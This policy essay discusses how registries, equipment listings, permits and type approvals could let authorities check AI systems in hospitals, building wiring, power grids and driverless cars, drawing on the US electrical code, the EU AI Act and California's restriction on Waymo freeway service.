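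If none of the 60 notes contains a serious mistake, the hospital can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate on similar consultations is below 5 per cent. A clinic that sees 100 patients a day could still get nearly five notes with serious mistakes each day, so doctors would have to keep checking the notes. The hospital should also measure how many planted mistakes its doctors catch, because the safety of the arrangement depends on their checks.

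The hospital should keep the recordings private and run them again whenever the supplier changes the model, so it needs to know when that happens. NHS England advises hospitals to get contractual rights to monitor performance and deal with new risks, including when the supplier updates the model. A hospital that has already signed without these rights can ask for them at renewal, when the supplier has most reason to agree.

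## Checking AI in buildings, power and transport

Electrical inspectors in the United States already approve some software because a certifier has listed it. This software runs in devices that stop a building from drawing more current than its cables can carry. Programs that plan a building's energy use, help run a power grid or drive a car do far more, but the authorities responsible for them have fewer listings to consult.

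| Setting | Downstream authority | What it can look up today | What it could learn from an AI registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building wiring | Electrical inspector | Certifiers' directories, which cover devices that limit current | What the program controlling those devices can and can't do |
| Grid connection | Electricity company | State equipment lists, such as California's | How the program behaves when it controls many buildings at once |
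| Critical infrastructure in the EU | National authorities, and local officials if they have access | Very little until the official registers open | Whether anyone independent has tested the system |
| Roads | Vehicle approval authority or state licensing department | Type approvals or operating permits | Restrictions that other authorities have imposed, and why |

### Software instead of thicker cables

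Any cable or electrical panel can carry only a limited amount of power, as Berkeley Lab's *Building Electrical Capacity Management* (2024) explains. Electricians have traditionally chosen cables thick enough for the largest load a building is likely to draw. A power control system, which is often cheaper, measures the current and turns down particular loads or power sources as the total approaches a set limit, so the cables need to carry only that limit.

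These systems entered the National Electrical Code (NEC) in 2020, according to Electrical Contractor's *Load control calculations for monitored and nonmonitored loads*. The 2026 edition covers them in Article 130. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *NEC 2026 adoption review* (2025) notes that electricians can now use a listed system to determine the size of a building's supply. Microgrid Knowledge's trade article *How National Electrical Code 2026 Changes Microgrid Economics* quotes the view that "smart controls can now replace infrastructure oversizing." That saves money, but it makes the listing more important, because the thinner cable installed may be too small for the load if the control fails.

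Suppose a house has a 100-amp supply and a calculated existing load of 60 amps under the code. The owner wants a car charger that draws 48 amps. Because charging can last for hours, the code treats it as a continuous load and requires 25 per cent extra capacity, which makes 60 amps for the charger. The total is 120 amps, so the owner would need a larger supply.

With a power control system, the owner can keep the existing one. The system's setting also counts as a continuous load, according to Hofkin, in *Article 130 Energy Management Systems*, a guide by an engineer at UL Solutions. The highest setting on a 100-amp supply is therefore 80 amps, since 80 plus 25 per cent is 100. The controller measures the current that the rest of the house is using and allows the charger:

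min(48, 80 − current used by the rest of the house)

When the rest of the house uses 20 amps, the charger can run at its full 48 amps. If someone turns on the oven and the clothes dryer and the rest of the house reaches 50 amps, the charger drops to 30. The car charges more slowly for a while, but the supply stays within its limit.

If the current sensor fails, the controller can no longer calculate how much capacity is left. Article 130 then requires it to move to a "predefined controlled state". In this house, it could hold the charger at 20 amps, because the calculation already allows 60 amps for everything else. The controller must also avoid tripping the breakers on circuits it doesn't control, so a fault in the car charging shouldn't switch off the freezer.

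### What the inspector and the electricity company look up

UL lists ordinary energy management equipment, such as a device that moves heating to hours when electricity is cheaper, under the category code PAZX. UL lists power control systems under QIJE, using the standard UL 3141. Under Article 130, a device that prevents overloads must be listed as a power control system, not just as energy management equipment.

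Product descriptions can blur this distinction. Rainforest Automation (2025) uses the term "energy management system" for a controller that slows a car charger to keep a house within its supply limit. An inspector enforcing the 2026 code should look for such a controller under QIJE. Where the 2023 edition is still in force, the relevant rules are in section 750.30, as UL Solutions' *Power Control Systems* explains.

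The inspector then compares the setting with the load calculation. A label on the equipment must show the setting and identify the loads it controls, and only qualified technicians may change the setting. In buildings other than homes, the label must also give the date of the calculation and identify the qualified person. In a house, the inspector can test the control in a few minutes by turning on the oven and watching the charger slow down.

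Electricity companies need similar information before they connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. California already has a public list that includes power control functions. The California Energy Commission's *Equipment Listing Request Instructions* (2021) require the manufacturer to send a test summary from a laboratory that OSHA recognises for the relevant standard. The summary must give the exact models, any extra devices the function needs, the operating modes tested and the longest response time in each mode. If a manufacturer submits a falsified report, the commission may ban it from the list permanently.

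The commission usually approves a complete request within 45 days and updates its lists three times a month. Manufacturers don't have to take part. The list covers only power control systems built into batteries or inverters, the devices that convert solar power for household use, so the charger controller in the example would not qualify unless it was built into a battery or inverter.

Some utilities and local governments use the state's lists when they consider applications. *PGE Process Instruction for Certified Equipment* describes the process at PG&E, a large Californian electricity company. Under its preferred method, applicants choose a listed inverter from a menu, so most of them don't need to check the list separately. An AI registry could work the same way if hospitals' purchasing forms or cities' permit forms drew their menus from it.

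### Why a current limit suits a listing

A laboratory can test a power control system by raising the load suddenly, measuring how long the current takes to fall below the limit, and then disconnecting the sensor. The result should hold in any building with the same equipment and correct settings, because how a cable heats up doesn't depend on who lives there. Results for the Epic sepsis model were less transferable between hospitals because its performance depended on the patients.

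UL 3141, like UL 3115, is an outline that no outside committee voted on. This matters less for a limit on electrical current than for AI in general, because anyone with a meter can check whether the current stayed below 80 amps.

But the laboratory has to measure the right quantity. In *2023 NEC 705.12(B)(6) (Engineering Supervision)*, a thread on an electricians' forum, one participant reports learning at a conference that UL 3141's compulsory tests covered only real power, the part that does useful work. Motors and some other equipment also draw current that does no useful work but still heats the cable. At 240 volts, 80 amps delivers 19.2 kilowatts if all the current does useful work. If only 80 per cent of the apparent power (volts times amps) were useful, delivering the same 19.2 kilowatts would take 100 amps and use up the safety margin.

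This remark is second-hand, and UL may have changed the tests since. UL's *Outline of Investigation for Power Control Systems* (2020) covers limits on either current or power. An inspector who relies on the limit to protect a cable should find out which kind the laboratory tested.

### A learning energy manager on top of listed equipment

Suppose an office building has ten car chargers, several heat pumps and a battery behind one power control system. The owner adds a program that learns when staff arrive, forecasts the weather and electricity prices, and decides when to run the equipment. Its decisions next month may differ from those an evaluator saw, but it can only request current. The power control system blocks any request that would take the building over its limit.

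| Claim | What supports it | Does it still hold after the program changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Breakers cut off overloaded circuits | The breakers' listing | Yes |
| The building stays within its supply limit | The power control listing and a correct setting | Yes, if the program can't change the setting |
| Loads return to a safe level if a sensor fails | The power control listing | Yes, on the same condition |
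| Rooms stay warm enough | Tests of the program in this building | Only after new tests |
| Staff find their cars charged by 5 pm | Tests of the program in this building | Only after new tests |
| The owner pays less for electricity | The owner's bills, compared with a fair estimate of what they would have been | Not necessarily |

The inspector can accept the electrical safety of this building without evaluating the learning program, provided the program can't raise the limit. A careless installer might give the program a technician's password to let it optimise the settings. The inspector should therefore ask the installer to log in as the program and try to raise the limit. If the attempt succeeds, the power control listing no longer shows that the building will stay within its supply.

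The same arrangement would help with other AI systems. If a simple, listed device can prevent the worst outcome, the authority needs to know much less about the AI. A triage program has no obvious equivalent, because no simple device can detect when the program has underrated the urgency of a patient's condition.

Even for buildings, the device protects only the wiring behind it. Suppose one company's program controls chargers in 1,000 houses like the one in the example and learns to start them all at midnight, when electricity becomes cheaper. Demand would rise by about 11.5 megawatts within seconds, which could overload the neighbourhood's transformers even though each house stays within its limit.

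The electricity company would therefore want a registry entry to state how many buildings the program can control, how fast it can change their combined demand, and what happens if it loses contact with them. An evaluator could test all three in simulation. UL's announcement about the data-centre energy manager it certified under UL 3115 included no such figures.

### Europe's register of high-risk AI

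Article 49 of the EU's AI Act sets out who must register in the public database of high-risk systems, Annex VIII lists the information they must provide, and Article 71 makes the European Commission responsible for running the database. But the database will omit much of the AI that an infrastructure authority would want to look up.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. *Article 49, EU AI Act* requires providers to register these systems "at national level" instead of in the central database. The one-sentence paragraph that sets this rule doesn't specify what the national registers should contain, require governments to publish them, or give local inspectors access to them.

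The central database has a restricted section for police, migration and border control systems, and only the Commission and certain national authorities can read it. Entries in that section leave out the description of how the system works, any certificate and the instructions for use, so even an official with access would have little to compare with the system in front of them.

Registering a system also does not involve testing it. The provider of a program that helps run a power grid will normally assess its own compliance, as providers do for most of the listed uses. An official could use the register to find out which company is responsible for the system and what it is for, but not whether anyone independent has tested it.

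The provider also makes the first judgement about whether its system counts as high-risk. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, AI used only for purposes such as convenience or "performance optimisation" does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The office's energy manager would probably not count, because the power control system keeps the building safe if the program fails. A program that decides when to cut off part of a grid to prevent a blackout would count. Many cases between these two will be doubtful.

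Providers can also claim an exemption for a system in one of the listed areas if it poses no significant risk. The Commission had proposed dropping the requirement to register such systems. *AI Omnibus*, published by the digital rights group EDRi, describes a letter in which 60 organisations, public bodies and individuals objected that companies could then avoid registration simply by claiming that their systems weren't high-risk.

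Legislators kept the requirement but shortened the entry. Providers must still name the exemption they rely on but no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system. National authorities can ask for the full assessment. Other readers will see that a provider has claimed an exemption but will find it hard to tell whether the claim is reasonable.

### When the register will open, and who could use it

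The Commission doesn't expect to open the central database until the second half of 2027, according to *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026). Companies probably don't have to register yet, because legislators postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. For infrastructure and the other listed uses, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. But Henning points out that the July amendments postponed most of the high-risk rules and not the separate article on registration, which could be read to mean that companies must already register in a database that doesn't exist.

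National registers may take longer. Forkast reported that in June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities that will oversee the Act. The exemption for systems already on sale will also leave gaps. If a company sells one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A privately owned heating plant could therefore install a new controller in 2031 that never had to comply.

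Suppose a city official inspects that plant in 2028 and finds an AI program controlling the pressure in its pipes. The central database won't include it. If the official can search the national register and finds an entry, they can confirm the provider's name and perhaps the intended purpose. If there is no entry, the program may be too old to need one, the provider may have decided it is not a safety component, or the provider may have broken the law. The official would have to ask the plant for the provider's written reasons and for test results, roughly as they would without a register.

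Article 26 of the Act creates a duty to check only for public authorities that use AI themselves. If such an authority finds that a high-risk system it plans to use is not in the EU database, it must not use the system. This resembles the rule that an inspector may accept only listed equipment, but the duty refers to the central database, so it is poorly suited to infrastructure systems, which belong in national registers. A government setting up a national register could give its own infrastructure operators an equivalent duty and let local officials search the register.

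### Approving a type of car and permitting a fleet

Cars are largely outside these rules. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, only a few articles apply to products such as vehicles, which have their own approval laws. Europe, Japan and many other places use type approval for vehicles. A technical service tests a sample of the model, and a government authority approves the type and checks that the manufacturer keeps building it the same way. Countries signed up to the same UN regulation accept each other's approvals, so the office that registers a car doesn't need to test its brakes.

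UN Regulation No. 157 extends this to automated systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. The regulation first limited them to 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h. If the driver doesn't take over when asked, the car must bring itself safely to a stop. Like the charger's fallback to 20 amps, this is a defined safe state that a tester can check, although stopping on a motorway is more dangerous than slowing a charger.

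UN regulators have also drawn up broader rules for automated driving systems. These combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with track tests, road tests and monitoring after approval. No track could reproduce every situation a car will meet, so the audit and the monitoring have to make up for what the tests leave out.

UN Regulation No. 156 deals with software updates, which most AI lists ignore. Manufacturers can give the approved software an identification number that an inspector reads through a standard socket in the car. The number must change if an update needs a new or extended approval. An inspector with the right reader can therefore match the car to its approval, although smaller updates may leave the number the same.

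The United States doesn't take part in this agreement, and manufacturers there certify their own cars against federal safety standards. California also requires companies to get a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before running driverless cars on public roads, and the application must describe the roads and conditions the cars are designed for. Unlike a type approval, which covers a model wherever the UN regulation applies, the permit covers only one company's operations in California.

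### California takes Waymo off the freeways

In November 2026 the DMV quickly narrowed the permit of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Waymo had been carrying passengers on freeways in five areas of the country, including Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and a driver's video of it spread widely.

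On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. The department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones that had continued despite corrective action (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The restriction applied to both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo kept its permits and could still use other roads.

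Waymo replied that the incidents at the construction site had caused no collisions or injuries. That counts in its favour, but the DMV was right to act before someone was hurt or a car crashed. Workers in a closed lane depend on drivers staying out of it, and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo had already halted freeway rides in the state once that year over safety problems. Cars that run the same software are also likely to share its faults, so three cars in one closure are better evidence about the rest of the fleet than three careless human drivers would be about other drivers.

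The case also shows an advantage of permits over listings. When Federal Pacific's circuit breakers lost their listings, those already installed in homes stayed there. The DMV could take every Waymo off California's freeways at once because a single company operates them all. An authority that approves AI running on a supplier's servers could similarly restrict particular uses all at once, if its approval gave it that power.

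The DMV's order did not apply outside California. Waymo chose to pause its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin too, but a less cautious company might have kept operating there, and local officials would have had to learn of the problem from the news. The DMV announced the restriction on 17 November, six days after it took effect. A shared registry could have shown other authorities the restriction and the reasons for it on the first day.

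Such a registry would also be more useful if it collected incidents systematically, because a mistake at three in the morning might not get the attention that the same mistake gets when it is filmed on a busy freeway. The DMV could compare companies more fairly if each one reported every entry into a closed road and the number of miles its vehicles had driven.

### How much should be public?

California publishes the inverter models that people connect to its grid, while the EU keeps AI in critical infrastructure out of its public database. Both choices are defensible. An attacker who knew which program and version ran a city's water pumps could look for a flaw in it without going near the waterworks. If the same program ran pumps in 50 cities, a public list would also show that one flaw could affect them all.

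Secrecy also has drawbacks. The official inspecting the heating plant can't check a register they aren't allowed to read, and outsiders can't spot wrong entries. Secrecy may not add much security either, because suppliers often announce their customers and public contracts can name the product. If a country gave every local inspector a password to a secret register, an attacker could read it by stealing one password.

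A registry can avoid much of this conflict by keeping records of products separate from records of where they are used. An entry stating that version 4.2 of a pump controller passed certain tests, and must not control pressures above a certain limit, is useful to every waterworks and gives an attacker fairly little information. NIST has long published the names and exact versions of encryption modules on the same basis. A record of which waterworks run version 4.2 is much more sensitive, and few people outside each waterworks and its regulator need it.

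Local officials could check a particular site without seeing the whole register. They would enter the site and the product's identification number, and the register would show only whether the installation was registered, suspended or not found. The registry could record each search and block anyone who searched for hundreds of sites.

Restrictions on use should generally be public, even for infrastructure. Now that Californians know driverless Waymos may not use freeways, any driver who sees one there can report it. The registry should hold back details of a security flaw until operators have had time to install a fix, but it should tell those operators about the flaw immediately and publicly mark the version as suspended for new installations. The public notice might alert an attacker that something was wrong, but without it another city could install the faulty version.
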